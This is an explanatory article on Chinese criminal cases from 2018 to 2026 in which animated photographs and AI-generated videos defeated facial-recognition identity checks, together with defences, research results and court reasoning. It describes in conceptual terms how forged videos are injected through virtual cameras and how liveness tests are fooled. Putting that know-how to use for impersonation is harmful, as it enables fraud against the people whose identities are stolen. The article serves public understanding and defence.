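# Chinese police cases of deepfakes used to defeat facial-recognition identity verification

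## How does an app check a face, and why did forged videos pass?

Since about 2018, people in China have turned photographs of strangers into videos in which the face moves, and used them to pass the face checks of tax, payment, shopping and social media services. Most readers would call these videos deepfakes. Chinese regulations use a broader term, deep synthesis, for text, images, sound or video that an algorithm generates or alters. The offenders in the Shanghai invoice case wanted false tax invoices, while those in a case that a Hangzhou court publicised in 2026 wanted access to shopping accounts. Most of the record comes from police, prosecutors, courts and state media, which often don't name the platform that accepted the forged face.

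In face verification, an app films the person in front of the device and compares their face with a stored photograph of the person they claim to be. This is a narrower task than identifying a stranger in a crowd, because the user has already supplied a name and the software only has to confirm it.

### Why so many services want a face

Chinese rules tie many online accounts to a person's legal identity, a practice called real-name verification. Early ministry rules, from July 2013, covered phone numbers (English text in DigiChina's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations*, 2013). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 extended the requirement to more services. Article 24 in the law's original numbering (English text in myctrl.tools' *Article 24*) requires companies offering internet access, phone lines, publishing or instant messaging to demand real identity information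 and refuse service to anyone who withholds it.

For payments, the turning point was July 2016, when a central bank rule barred payment companies from opening anonymous or false-name accounts, as 北京青年报 (2016), the Beijing Youth Daily, reported. Almost half of China's 2.63 billion personal payment accounts lacked a verified name at the time. 中新网 (2016), the website of China News Service, reported that Alipay would not let users without one receive transfers or the cash gifts known as red packets, and that WeChat Pay warned of limits on collecting money. Under the 2016 limits, the most restricted of three account classes could pay out no more than 1,000 yuan from its balance over the whole life of the account. A face check was not yet essential, because users could prove who they were by uploading an identity card, linking a bank card or paying a utility bill through the app.

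Tax invoicing also moved to online identity checks. The State Taxation Administration (国家税务总局) began a pilot of fully digital invoices in December 2021, after the Shanghai case had come to light, and later extended it across the country. Businesses previously had to collect a special device before they could issue invoices. Under the new system they pass an online "real-person authentication" instead, and a new company that qualifies can issue invoices from the day it opens. Because a Chinese invoice can support the buyer's tax deduction, people will pay for the ability to issue one in somebody else's name.

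None of these services meet the customer in person, and an identity number or a picture of an identity card shows only that the user has obtained it. Checking the user's face seems to solve this problem, because the user always has it available, an official photograph already exists for comparison, and the check takes seconds. But people also show their faces in public and post pictures of them online, so others can get the images needed for a forgery.

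### Face matching and liveness

In a November 2026 China National Radio broadcast prompted by the Hangzhou case, Fudan University researcher Zhang Xiaohan divided the check into two tests (马, 于 and 王, 2026, *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*). Face matching tests whether the face belongs to the person the user claims to be, and the liveness check tests whether a living person is at the phone. If the user passes both, the app accepts the claimed identity.

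Matching software typically converts each face into a long list of numbers and measures how close the list from the phone is to the list from the stored photograph. If they are close enough, the software treats the two faces as the same person's. It has to allow for a new haircut, bad light and several years of ageing, so a clear photograph of the right person will normally pass. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the camera filmed a live face or a printed photograph. Zhang spent so little time on this first test because most people who attack these systems with AI can get an original photograph of the victim, which is enough to pass it.

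The liveness check is meant to stop someone from passing with a photograph. The app tells the user to nod, blink, turn their head or open their mouth, which a printed photo cannot do. Some apps also flash colours on the phone's screen and check whether the face reflects them.

But a nod was only indirect evidence of life, and it worked because forging one from a still picture used to take skill and time. In *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026), Wei Jiaqi, a senior expert at Tianyi Security Technology, told Science and Technology Daily in October 2026 that generative AI can now produce a highly realistic moving face from a single photograph and imitate the movements that a check demands. Zhang dated the change to the past two years or so, and said that AI video now handles the coloured reflections well, along with nods and open mouths. An animated photograph of the victim therefore meets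 both tests, because it shows the right face and the expected signs of life.

Asking for movements in a random order gives some protection against a video prepared in advance. But Firc, Drtil and colleagues point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) that a forger can also generate the response live, with software that copies an operator's movements onto the victim's face.

### Fakes shown to a camera and injected videos

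A fake face can reach the app in two ways. In a presentation attack, the forger holds something up to the camera, such as a print, a mask or a second screen that plays the video. In an injection attack, the app receives a prepared video in place of the picture from the device's camera, as happened in the Hangzhou case. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and warns that liveness checks which stop many presentation attacks may be inadequate against injection.

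One reason forged videos passed is that a detector trained to spot a second screen can miss an injected video. Filming a face on a screen can leave traces, such as glare on the glass, a flat surface where the nose should stand out, or the fine grid of the display. An injected video never passes in front of the phone's lens, so it lacks these traces.

A more fundamental reason is that the server cannot confirm that a video has just come from the phone's camera. It receives only the data that the phone sends, and the person whose identity is in doubt controls the phone. If the injected video were a genuine recording of the victim nodding and blinking, even a perfect deepfake detector would correctly pass it, since no part of the picture is fake. The verification would still be worthless, because the victim was not at the phone when it took place.

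Zhang called this the first of two difficulties in stopping such attacks. The service must be able to rely on the user's device to prevent anyone from altering or injecting data, but some cheap phones, and phones whose owners have removed the maker's restrictions, cannot be relied on to do this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) likewise treats injection as a problem of both biometrics and information security, so it drew its working group on injection from a committee for each, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*.

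Researchers had documented weaknesses in the apps' design before the 2026 interviews. In a 2023 Fudan study, *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that most of the apps they examined were vulnerable to at least one of four types of attack.

### Defences and their limits

The oldest defence is to examine the image more closely. An unnamed employee of a large bank told the radio reporters that its remote check looks at more than the requested movements. The system may also examine the noise left by the camera sensor, the consistency of light and shadow, the image's texture and its three-dimensional depth.

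Other services may do much less. *AI伪造人脸能通关，安全防线需主动补位* (2026), a commentary in 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), blamed platforms that simplify verification for users' convenience and settle for cheap movement tests. *AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), a People's Daily Online commentary carried on the website of 法治日报 (Legal Daily), added that some platforms buy the check from an outside supplier and do not control its algorithm, so each side can blame the other when the check fails. Both explanations are plausible, but neither commentary names a platform or gives a figure, so they do not show how common these practices are.

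Detectors that analyze the picture can miss new kinds of fakes because they learn from old ones. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) describes detectors that learn cues such as depth, reflection and texture, and that do well on data like their training data but worse on anything else. Commercial products also vary widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a test of 18 liveness systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. Twelve were passive, meaning that the user does nothing special, and only one of those met the threshold for catching attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The test used fakes presented to a camera, so a high score is not evidence that a system resists injected video.

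The experiment by Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology is more relevant to injected video, though very small. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with a live face swap fed to the system in place of the camera picture. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by a random series of gestures. The researchers measured how well a ready-made detector told fake from real by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC was 0.878 for the still segment and 0.988 for the gestures together.

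That is a large gain, but it is hard to say what produced it. No category of gesture on its own showed an improvement distinguishable from chance. Facial expressions, which include the mouth-opening common in Chinese apps, showed no clear benefit, and one category lowered the score against one of the two face-swap programs. Some of the gain may come from averaging over more footage. The complete system, which also required every gesture to be made in time, missed 2.8% of the attacks (two) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (four).

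A different approach ignores the face and examines the source of the video. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the verification company Verigram in Kazakhstan, trained a model to tell from technical data about a session whether the video came from a physical camera or from a virtual one, that is, from software posing as a camera. They had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, all in web browsers. The trade-off they found is steep:

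| Virtual-camera sessions let through | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

No shopping platform could use the second setting, let alone the third. The company's researchers propose using the lenient setting as one layer, backed by other checks. They report that more training data noticeably improved the results.

A camera that can prove where a picture came from would be better than guessing. 张 (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, presented such a design for IIFAA, an industry alliance that Ant Group founded in 2015 with Alibaba, Huawei and others. A protected part of the phone, which ordinary apps can't reach, adds a digital signature to each image so that the server can detect whether someone swapped or altered it on the way. Several phone makers had adopted the standard by May 2024, but the alliance was still calling on the industry to write one for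 web pages. The protection also depends on the phone having the hardware, and the service still needs its liveness check because the camera will sign a picture of a second screen too.

The US standards agency NIST, in its *Threats and Security Considerations*, combines these defences against injection: authenticated sensors, protected channels between device and server, analysis of incoming video for signs of forgery, and both active and passive liveness checks. Standard tests of resistance to injection are more recent. The established international test standard for presentation attacks does not cover injection through a virtual camera, as Firc and colleagues note. Europe has had a specification since November 2024, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the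 laboratory iBeta began testing products against it in June 2026, and an ISO counterpart is planned for 2027. At least one commercial product has met the European specification's "High" level in an accredited laboratory, as SecurityBrief Asia's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026) reported in February. A well-built system can therefore resist the injection attacks that a laboratory tries, but these results don't show whether the apps in the Chinese cases had comparable defences.

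Zhang's second difficulty is cost. Forging has become cheap, but a service would have to run resource-intensive checks on every request, nearly all of them from honest users, and it may not be able to afford that. Wrongly rejecting genuine users would add to the cost. If a service with a million genuine checks a day rejected users at the rate in the Brno experiment, it would turn away about 111,000 people daily, and each of them would need another way to verify their identity.

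Wei told Science and Technology Daily that face recognition is still valuable, but that nobody should treat it as absolutely reliable proof of identity. He wants services to layer their defences and test them against the newest generators and unfamiliar combinations of attacks, as well as known samples.

Zhang recommended that ordinary users add a second factor, such as a code sent to their phone, so that a forged face alone cannot open the account. This protects an existing account if its owner still controls the registered number. It does much less when a fraudster opens a new account in a stranger's name, unless the service also confirms that the phone number belongs to the stranger, because the code goes to whatever number the fraudster supplies.

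## What happened in Shanghai, Hefei and the later police cases?

In Quzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, Zhang, Yu and others used unspecified technical means to pass Alipay's face check, registered payment accounts with other people's data and made tens of thousands of yuan. Xinhua (2022) summarised a criminal ruling in the case by the city's Intermediate People's Court in *多地现“变脸”诈骗案*, but gave no date, sentence or number of accounts and did not explain how the accounts earned money. The convictions probably stood, because Chinese appeal courts issue a ruling rather than a judgment when they uphold a lower court's verdict, although courts also use rulings for other purposes, such as ordering a retrial.

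### The early trade in faces

Anyone who wanted to copy the Quzhou group could buy what they needed on ordinary shopping sites. Shen's *Sellers offer a way to beat facial recognition in China* describes vendors who animated still photographs so that customers could get fake profiles verified on the dating app Tantan.

In July 2020, Xinhua reported in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* (2020) that a trader was offering 20,000 sets of face photographs at half a yuan each. He Yanzhe, who worked at a national standards institute, told the reporters that a photograph of a stranger's face is not very dangerous on its own, but becomes risky when sold with the person's identity number, bank card and phone number, as these traders did. One seller said his stock came from online lending and recruitment platforms, but did not say how it had been extracted. Another claimed that his tools could unfreeze WeChat and Alipay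 accounts and pass the checks for dating sites and phone cards. He sent screenshots as proof, but he had a reason to exaggerate because he was trying to make a sale.

Xinhua's 2020 investigation also covered a police case in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen. In August 2019 police there learned that someone had used a resident's driving licence online to take penalty points for traffic offences. By July 2020 they had arrested 13 suspects in Guangdong, Henan, Shandong and elsewhere. The suspects animated illegally obtained photographs and sold fake registrations and face payments to other criminal groups.

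### The Shanghai invoice case

The Shanghai case is the best known, largely because of the 500 million yuan (about US$76 million) associated with it. Most accounts go back to Lan Tianming's March 2021 article in the state newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业，护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*. The procuratorate of Shanghai's Hongkou District had prosecuted several defendants for issuing false invoices, and that case led to a second one about defeating facial-recognition checks.

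In China, a company needs an official tax invoice, or *fapiao*, to prove a cost to the tax office. With a "special" value-added tax (VAT) invoice, the buyer can also subtract the VAT it paid from the VAT it owes. *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) described a gang that sold false VAT invoices to oil firms for this kind of refund. The Shanghai invoices were "ordinary" ones, which generally don't let the buyer subtract VAT. But a company can still use an ordinary invoice to record an expense, and if the purchase never happened, it pays too little tax on its profits.

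Buyers also risk prosecution. 陈 and 袁 (2024) reported on a husband and wife in Shaoxing, also in Zhejiang, whose supply-chain company bought invoices to offset its tax. Investigators caught them years later, and a court fined the company and convicted them both.

To sell such invoices, a gang needs a registered company, but the company needs no goods or staff. If this shell company is registered in a stranger's name, tax inspectors who look for the owner will find someone who has never heard of it. In the Shanghai case, the gang registered its shell companies through a government service platform, where the decisive step was a face check of the person registering. Members who specialised in beating this check bought portraits and identity data, animated the portraits and injected the videos. According to Lan, they also beat the face check in an app that manages electronic business licences.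 The gang could then add a clerk to a company's licence and use the licence under the clerk's identity. The specialists told investigators they had beaten the face checks in many other widely used apps. Some suspects also opened new accounts to collect apps' new-user bonuses.

The prosecutors named Wu and Zhou in a notice posted on WeChat in January 2021. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* cited the notice and added that the pair had operated since 2018. It reported that prosecutors had charged them with "the crime", which could mean issuing the invoices, beating the face checks or both.

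In October 2021, *小心！有人破解“人脸识别”技术* (Xinmin Evening News, 2021) reported on a press conference held by the Hongkou prosecutors. The prosecutors described people who had beaten the checks for the invoice issuers, and had done the same for other clients on government, security, payment and shopping apps. These people were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. The newspaper did not give their names or sentences.

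Wu and Zhou may well be these helpers, since two people fit the description of a small specialist service better than that of the "several defendants" who issued the invoices. But Lan treated the specialists as members of the gang, and it is unclear from the published accounts which role Wu and Zhou played.

### How the story changed abroad

Lan gave 500 million yuan as the total on the invoices, including tax. Biometric Update mistakenly reported this as the sum the pair had "netted" in *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*. The AI Vulnerability Database, a reference work for security researchers, repeats the mistake in *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), which states that two individuals managed to "fraudulently collect $77 million".

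The sellers must have earned much less than the 500 million yuan on the false invoices, because a buyer has no reason to pay more for an invoice than the tax it saves. If the buyers were companies paying the standard 25% tax on profits, the invented expenses would have saved them at most 125 million yuan, and the sellers would have earned less than that. None of the reports gives the sellers' actual income.

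AVID also reports that the two men used the attack to enter the local government's tax system. In Lan's account, the forged faces got past the checks for registering a company and using its licence, and the invoices came afterwards. ID Tech Wire described Wu and Zhou as the founders of the shell company, but the Chinese reports do not establish this. TechNadu called them "a couple" and wrote that their invoices had set off alarms in the tax system, a detail that is not in Lan's article.

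### The Hefei video makers

In April 2021, police in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, broke up a group that made forged videos for other criminals. The arrests were part of a national Ministry of Public Security campaign against online crime. Wang Xiangrui, an officer in the cyber unit of the Baohe district police, told Xinhua that there were eight suspects. Most had no steady job, and some had not finished high school. They had taught themselves the work in a few months from a course bought online.

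Police found more than ten gigabytes of face data on the suspects' computers, sorted into folders. Each person's full set contained both sides of their identity card, a picture of them holding it, and a selfie. Traders called these sets "material" and had resold them many times without the knowledge of the people pictured. A suspect surnamed Ma said that a video sold for only 2 to 10 yuan, but that customers often ordered hundreds or thousands. The videos helped buyers register phone cards in other people's names. These cards are useful for further fraud because many services send security codes to the registered number.

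Xinhua did not name the phone companies whose checks failed, and did not say how many victims there were or how much money the group made. It published the article a year after the arrests and did not report a court outcome.

### Were these deepfakes?

"Deepfake" usually means video or sound made with deep learning, a technique in which software learns from many examples. Often it means a face swap, where one person's face replaces another's in a video. Xinhua reported such a case from Wenzhou, where a man lost almost 50,000 yuan to a video caller who used a face swap to look like his friend. The swindler had taken the face from videos the friend had posted online.

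The early attacks on face checks look different. The Shanghai specialists used an app to make a portrait nod and blink. The Longgang police spoke of "AI face-swapping", but the method they described did not replace one face with another. The Hefei police said artificial intelligence was used. Around the same time, though, a course seller showed Xinhua a program that located the features in a photograph and moved them according to preset values. Software can do that with or without deep learning.

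TechNadu called the Shanghai videos deepfakes but said in the same article that the process was not very sophisticated. The word fits all these cases if it means any convincing false video of a real person, and they also fall under the broader Chinese term "deep synthesis". But the reports on Shanghai and Longgang do not show that deep learning was used, which a narrower definition would require, so "animated photograph" is the safer description for both.

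### Hangzhou and Guiyang

There is less doubt about a case that police in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, announced on 13 September 2024. A translated news report, AI Incident Database's *Zhejiang Hangzhou releases the interim results of the summer public security crackdown* (2024), describes suspects who gave a generative model hosted abroad a stolen photograph and a written description of the movement they wanted. The model produced a video of the person in the photograph opening their mouth, blinking or turning their head.

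The Hangzhou suspects logged in to existing accounts, whereas those in Quzhou, Shanghai and Hefei had created new accounts and registrations or helped others do so. The Hangzhou group collected whatever information the owners had stored in their accounts, partly to pry into their private lives and partly to sell it to fraud gangs. Police discovered the scheme in June 2024 and in August arrested four men aged 23 to 29 in Anhui, Guizhou and Zhejiang. Police put the gang's profit at nearly 200,000 yuan and described the service only as a leading platform. The men were in detention at the time of the report.

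A case from Kaiyang County in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, would add medical insurance to the list of targets. In December 2024 a Ms Li learned that someone had used her insurance account to buy more than 10,000 yuan of expensive traditional medicines elsewhere. According to AISecurius' *Scammers Use AI to Forge Face-Swap Videos*, the thieves had logged in to the insurance app with a forged video of her face and shown her payment code at a pharmacy. Police caught them quickly. But AISecurius sells protection against this kind of fraud, and its blog post cites no police notice or news report and does not give the number of suspects. The theft is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the other cases.

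### Jiaozhou: 80,000 accounts

The largest operation by number of accounts was in Jiaozhou, a county-level city in Qingdao, Shandong province. It was public by March 2026, the date of the OECD incident entry *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*. Xinhua (2026) published the fullest report in June, *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链*.

The suspects bought names, ID numbers and ID photos through a foreign chat service. They used foreign AI tools to sharpen the photos and make the faces blink and shake their heads. They then injected the videos into the facial-recognition checks of major social media and short-video platforms, which Xinhua did not name, and sold the verified accounts. The buyers advertised foreign gambling and pornography sites, and wanted verified accounts because the platforms let them post more freely than unverified ones.

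Police arrested 14 people in four provinces. Most were in their twenties and unemployed, and the youngest had just turned 18. Officers seized more than 80 computers and phones, 60 rented cloud servers and over 50,000 videos. By their count, the gang had sold more than 80,000 accounts and made over 600,000 yuan. In June 2026 the case was with the procuratorate, which had to decide whether to prosecute.

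These figures work out at 7.5 yuan an account, but Liu Zhengda, a squad leader in the Jiaozhou cyber police, told Xinhua that many accounts sold for 30 to 50 yuan. At those prices, 80,000 accounts would have brought in 2.4 million to 4 million yuan.

The police may have counted profit after costs. The suspects paid 5 to 10 yuan for each person's data, so 80,000 records would have cost them 400,000 to 800,000 yuan. Even at the lowest account price and the highest data price, they would have had 1.6 million yuan left. Servers and failed registrations would then have had to cost another million. The suspects may also have spent less on data, because there were fewer videos than accounts, which suggests the gang used some faces more than once.

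Alternatively, "many" accounts may have meant only a minority. If 600,000 yuan was the gang's total revenue, at most a quarter of the accounts can have sold for 30 yuan, or 15% for 50 yuan, even if the gang gave all the others away. The rest would have sold for a few yuan each, perhaps in bulk to resellers.

The police may also have missed part of the money. Most payments were in virtual currency, which investigators told Xinhua had made their work harder. Accounts listed on a seized server are easier to count than payments scattered across digital wallets. Missed payments seem the most likely main cause, although the other two may have contributed. If so, the 600,000 yuan is only what the police could document, and the gang may have earned several times as much. The Hangzhou figure of nearly 200,000 yuan could be too low for the same reason.

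### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The clearest change is in the tools. The Shanghai specialists used an app that animated portraits, and by 2024 the Hangzhou suspects could type the movement they wanted. The Hefei suspects had already shown that the work did not require much skill. Jiang Baoliang, a lawyer in Qingdao, told Xinhua that AI tools had since made such crimes easier and much cheaper to commit.

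The prices in the reports do not show a steady fall:

| Reported in | What was for sale | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | One set of face photographs, in bulk | 0.5 |
| 2020 | Animation software with instructions | 35 |
| 2021 | One portrait with identity data (Shanghai) | 30 |
| 2021 | Beating one face check (Shanghai) | 25–300 |
| 2022 | One forged video (Hefei) | 2–10 |
| 2022 | Animation software with a course | 400 or 800 |
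| 2026 | One person's data and photograph (Jiaozhou) | 5–10 |
| 2026 | One verified account (Jiaozhou) | 30–50 |

Some of these prices are asking prices, others come from suspects or police, and they cover different goods. The Shanghai fee covered getting past a check, while a Hefei customer received only a video and still had to use it. Identity data was cheaper in Jiaozhou than in Shanghai, and the 2020 trader asked for even less. Old sets of data that have changed hands many times are presumably worth less than a new, sharp portrait.

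By 2021, sellers and suspects had already claimed success against payment, dating, phone and government services. The Jiaozhou gang stands out for its volume. While the Shanghai specialists charged by the job, the Jiaozhou suspects made accounts in bulk and sold them ready-made, so their customers never had to deal with a face check.

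## How did investigators, prosecutors and courts treat the offence?

Police look for the advertisements that sellers of forged face checks need to reach strangers. In March 2026, officers on a routine online patrol found a service offering to get past real-name face verification for 90 to 100 yuan a time. On 19 March they caught two men, both surnamed Wang. Shanghai Observer's *90元一次！“AI换脸”骗过人脸识别，两男子代证实名认证获刑* (2026) reported in November that Shanghai's Huangpu District court had convicted them.

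### How police and prosecutors build a case

Other cases start with a victim, as in Longgang, where someone had misused a resident's driving licence. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, also wants to spot fraud before anyone reports it. At a July 2026 press conference covered by Science and Technology Daily, Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, described risk models that combine warning signs such as video requests from abroad and repeated retrieval of face images within a short time.

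After an arrest, the authorities have to show what the software did and what the suspects earned from it. In the Huangpu case, the evidence included an expert opinion on the software, back-end data and payment records. The district's procuratorate, which prosecutes crimes, received the file on 12 May. Its prosecutor questioned the two suspects about how the software worked, what they knew and how much they had earned. An audit attributed 230 accounts and more than 10,000 yuan to the man the reports call Wang A, and 160-odd accounts and nearly 8,000 yuan to Wang B. The two worked together, so some accounts may appear in both totals.

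The Jiaozhou police, who were investigating a larger network, traced money and data along the whole chain before making their arrests. Payments in virtual currency made the investigation harder. So did the gang's software, they told Xinhua, because all of it ran on servers abroad. Hu Changlong, a law professor at Shandong University, recommended better laboratories for electronic evidence and permanent cooperation between police and internet companies.

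A case in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, presented similar obstacles. The defendant found work in chat groups on a foreign app, and had to pay a deposit in virtual currency to join. Legal experts told CCTV News that evidence in such frauds disappears faster than in traditional telephone and online fraud (*大学生用“AI人脸伪造视频”盗刷5万余元 起底新型黑灰产业链*, 2026). Foreign servers often generate the videos, and virtual phone numbers and changing network addresses hide the people behind them.

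Suspects with technical training may also dispute the evidence. Procuratorate Daily (2023) described a Beijing case, unrelated to face checks, in which a former operations director surnamed Gong was accused of taking client data from his old company. Gong said he had copied the files while he still worked there. Prosecutors and technicians examined 105 of them and found that 91 contained data created after he left.

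### Rugao: the video as personal information

Prosecutors have had to charge people who fool face checks under offences written for other purposes, usually infringing citizens' personal information, which covers illegally obtaining, selling or providing personal data. The people who beat face checks for the Shanghai invoice sellers were convicted of this offence, and the Jiaozhou police classified their case the same way.

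The clearest reasoning comes from a case in Rugao, Jiangsu province, described in Yangtse Evening Post's *AI变脸“复活”被封微信号？三人靠这招牟利数万被判刑！* (2026). From July 2020 to March 2021, three defendants offered to restore blocked WeChat accounts. Marketers and criminals had taken over accounts verified in other people's names, and WeChat had blocked the accounts for suspected violations. The people using the accounts could not appeal because they were not the verified owners. The defendants obtained the owners' identity numbers and photographs and animated the photographs into videos, which they either used to unblock the accounts themselves or sold.

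The court held that buying or receiving the numbers and photographs was illegally obtaining personal information. Using the videos to unblock accounts for customers, or selling the videos, was illegally selling or providing it. The videos themselves counted as personal information because a face reflects physical features that nobody can replace and can identify a particular person, alone or together with other data.

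Such conduct is a crime only if it is serious, and illegal gains of 5,000 yuan are enough to meet that threshold. The three defendants had each made between 14,770 and 19,720 yuan. In July 2022 the court sentenced them to terms of eight to eleven months and suspended two of the three sentences. The defendants had confessed and handed over their gains.

Because the court relied on the money, it did not have to decide how many people's face data must be involved for the offence to be a crime. A 2017 judicial interpretation sets the threshold at 50 records for the most sensitive categories, such as a person's movements or finances. The threshold is 500 for health records and other data that could affect someone's safety or property, and 5,000 for everything else. Chen Leifeng, a prosecutor in Shanghai's Fengxian District, told Procuratorate Daily that the interpretation does not expressly list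 face data. She argued that face data still qualifies as personal information because the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law cover biometric data. This does not determine which of the three thresholds applies.

The Rugao approach makes suppliers easy to prosecute. Someone who sells a forged video has already provided personal information, even if the buyer never uses the video or the app rejects it. But deceiving the platform is not part of the crime under this approach.

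The case was recently added to the People's Court Case Library, a collection of cases that the Supreme People's Court has approved as references for other courts. The reasoning in the Rugao case is therefore likely to influence judges well beyond Jiangsu.

### Huangpu: can someone "control" a system by deceiving it?

The Huangpu prosecutors treated the offence differently. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the two Wangs verified accounts for customers who sent them other people's identity documents and photographs. They also bought unverified accounts and strangers' data, verified the accounts and resold them.

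Police proposed charging Wang A and Wang B with illegally obtaining data from a computer information system. The prosecutors objected that the men had not broken into the platform or taken any data stored there. They argued that the men had used technical means to get around the face check and deceive the verification program into passing them "voluntarily". The prosecutors changed the charge to illegally controlling a computer information system, and the court agreed. It sentenced Wang A to ten months and Wang B to eight, with both terms suspended for a year.

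There is some basis for treating these cases as illegal control of a computer system. Article 285 of the Criminal Law covers people who use "technical means" to control a system, as well as those who break into it, and feeding a forged video to an app is plainly a technical means. The platform also lost control of its own decision about which accounts to treat as verified.

But the word "control" normally implies being able to give commands. Xinhua's *公安部公布打击整治网络违法犯罪10起典型案例* (2026) summarises a more typical example from Guangzhou, which the ministry publicised in September 2026. Police there said that a group had exploited a flaw in a technology company's system and illegally controlled more than 300,000 devices. The Wangs could not give commands to the face-check system. It ran as its designers intended and gave the wrong answer because it received false input. Logging in with a stolen password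 also makes a system reach a false result, but few people would call that controlling it.

Prosecutors could reply that typing a password is not a technical means of defeating a check. That would limit the offence, but the technique would then decide whether it applied, and the word "control" would add little. Prosecutors were right to reject the data charge on these facts, but the charge that replaced it fits poorly.

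The charge used in Rugao seems to fit better. Both men obtained other people's identity data and used it for profit, each earning more than 5,000 yuan. Shanghai Observer did not explain why the prosecutors chose a different one. They may have wanted a charge that reflected the attack on the face check itself. Because the men pleaded guilty and accepted punishment, they had little reason to contest the prosecutors' legal theory in court.

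The choice of charge probably made no difference to the maximum prison term. Obtaining data and controlling a system fall under the same paragraph of Article 285 and carry the same range of penalties, and the basic range for infringing personal information also ends at three years. The choice may have affected the fines. Under the 2017 interpretation, the recommended fine for personal-information crimes is one to five times the illegal gains, and each Rugao defendant was fined slightly more than they had earned. The Wangs paid 4,000 and 3,000 yuan, less than half of their gains.

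In Gong's case, police proposed a charge of damaging a computer information system. Prosecutors charged Gong with infringing personal information instead, because they found that the company's server still worked normally. The court sentenced Gong to four years and three months.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about how much the criminal law needs to change. Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi (2024) argue in *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏* that existing offences are enough if courts apply them fully. They criticise a tendency to favour offences that protect public order, sometimes stretching them by analogy, while neglecting the harm to the person whose face is used. They want courts to punish each separate act an offender commits, not only the most serious. In the Huangpu case, their approach would favour a conviction for a personal-information offence, perhaps alongside a second for defeating the check.

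Liu Wentao (2023), in *AI换脸技术的应用风险及法律规制*, is less satisfied with existing law. He argues that China has no systematic regime for face-swapping, and calls for heavier criminal penalties and stricter civil liability. Both articles appeared before the Huangpu prosecution and deal with face-swapping in general, so the debate has not yet addressed "control" in cases like this one.

### When the forged face led to theft

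The charges are more familiar in cases where money was taken from someone's account. In Nanjing, a man surnamed Fu bought more than 1.95 million personal records and used face-swapping software to get into 23 people's payment accounts. According to CCTV News' *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025), he changed the password and linked phone number on five accounts. He used a bank card linked to one of those five to buy two mobile phones for a total of 15,996 yuan.

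In October 2024 the Xuanwu District court sentenced Fu to four and a half years for infringing citizens' personal information and credit card fraud. Chinese criminal law uses the term "credit card" for debit cards too, so the card may have been a debit card.

Fu had tried several payment platforms but succeeded on only one. Prosecutor Xu Jia blamed that platform for letting users change a password with a face check alone, and said another layer of authentication would have stopped Fu. The procuratorate sent the platform a warning letter, and the platform fixed the problem.

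The Changsha defendant, surnamed Wu, was a university student close to graduating who worked with fraud gangs. The gangs tricked victims into giving up their data and sent it to Wu, along with the security codes for the victims' payment accounts. Wu bought access to a service that turned the victims' photographs into videos, and he used the videos and codes to reset payment passwords. Other members of the network then emptied the linked bank accounts. In less than four months, three victims lost more than 50,000 yuan.

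The Yuhua District court sentenced Wu to one year and ten months, taking into account that he had turned himself in, shown remorse and compensated the victims. CCTV News did not name the charge.

| Case | Charge | Money involved | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rugao, 2022 | Infringing citizens' personal information | Gains of about 14,800–19,700 yuan each | 8–11 months, two of three suspended; fines of 15,000–20,000 yuan |
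| Nanjing, 2024 | Infringing citizens' personal information; credit card fraud | 15,996 yuan stolen | 4 years 6 months |
| Changsha, 2026 | Not reported | Over 50,000 yuan stolen | 1 year 10 months; fine of 3,000 yuan |
| Huangpu, 2026 | Illegally controlling a computer information system | Gains of nearly 8,000 and over 10,000 yuan | 8 and 10 months, both suspended; fines of 3,000 and 4,000 yuan |

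Fu stole less than a third of the amount lost in Changsha but received a sentence more than twice as long, most likely because of the 1.95 million records. Even if all of them were in the least sensitive category, he had 390 times the number needed for a crime, and ten times that number is enough to raise the sentencing range to between three and seven years. Wu's surrender and the compensation he paid would also have widened the gap.

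### Public-interest lawsuits

A criminal conviction does not by itself compensate the people whose faces were used, and many of them may never learn of the misuse. Chinese law therefore allows procuratorates, certain consumer groups and other designated organisations to bring civil suits on the public's behalf when many people's data is misused. Prosecutors in Nanjing attached one of these public-interest lawsuits to Fu's criminal case.

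Prosecutors can also bring a separate civil suit. Haixia Dushi Bao (2024) described a Hangzhou case about pornographic face-swaps. The procuratorate of Xiaoshan District opened the civil case on 14 April 2023 and published a notice the same day, giving other eligible organisations a chance to sue. None did, so the prosecutors filed suit on 9 June, and the Hangzhou Internet Court heard the case on 28 July.

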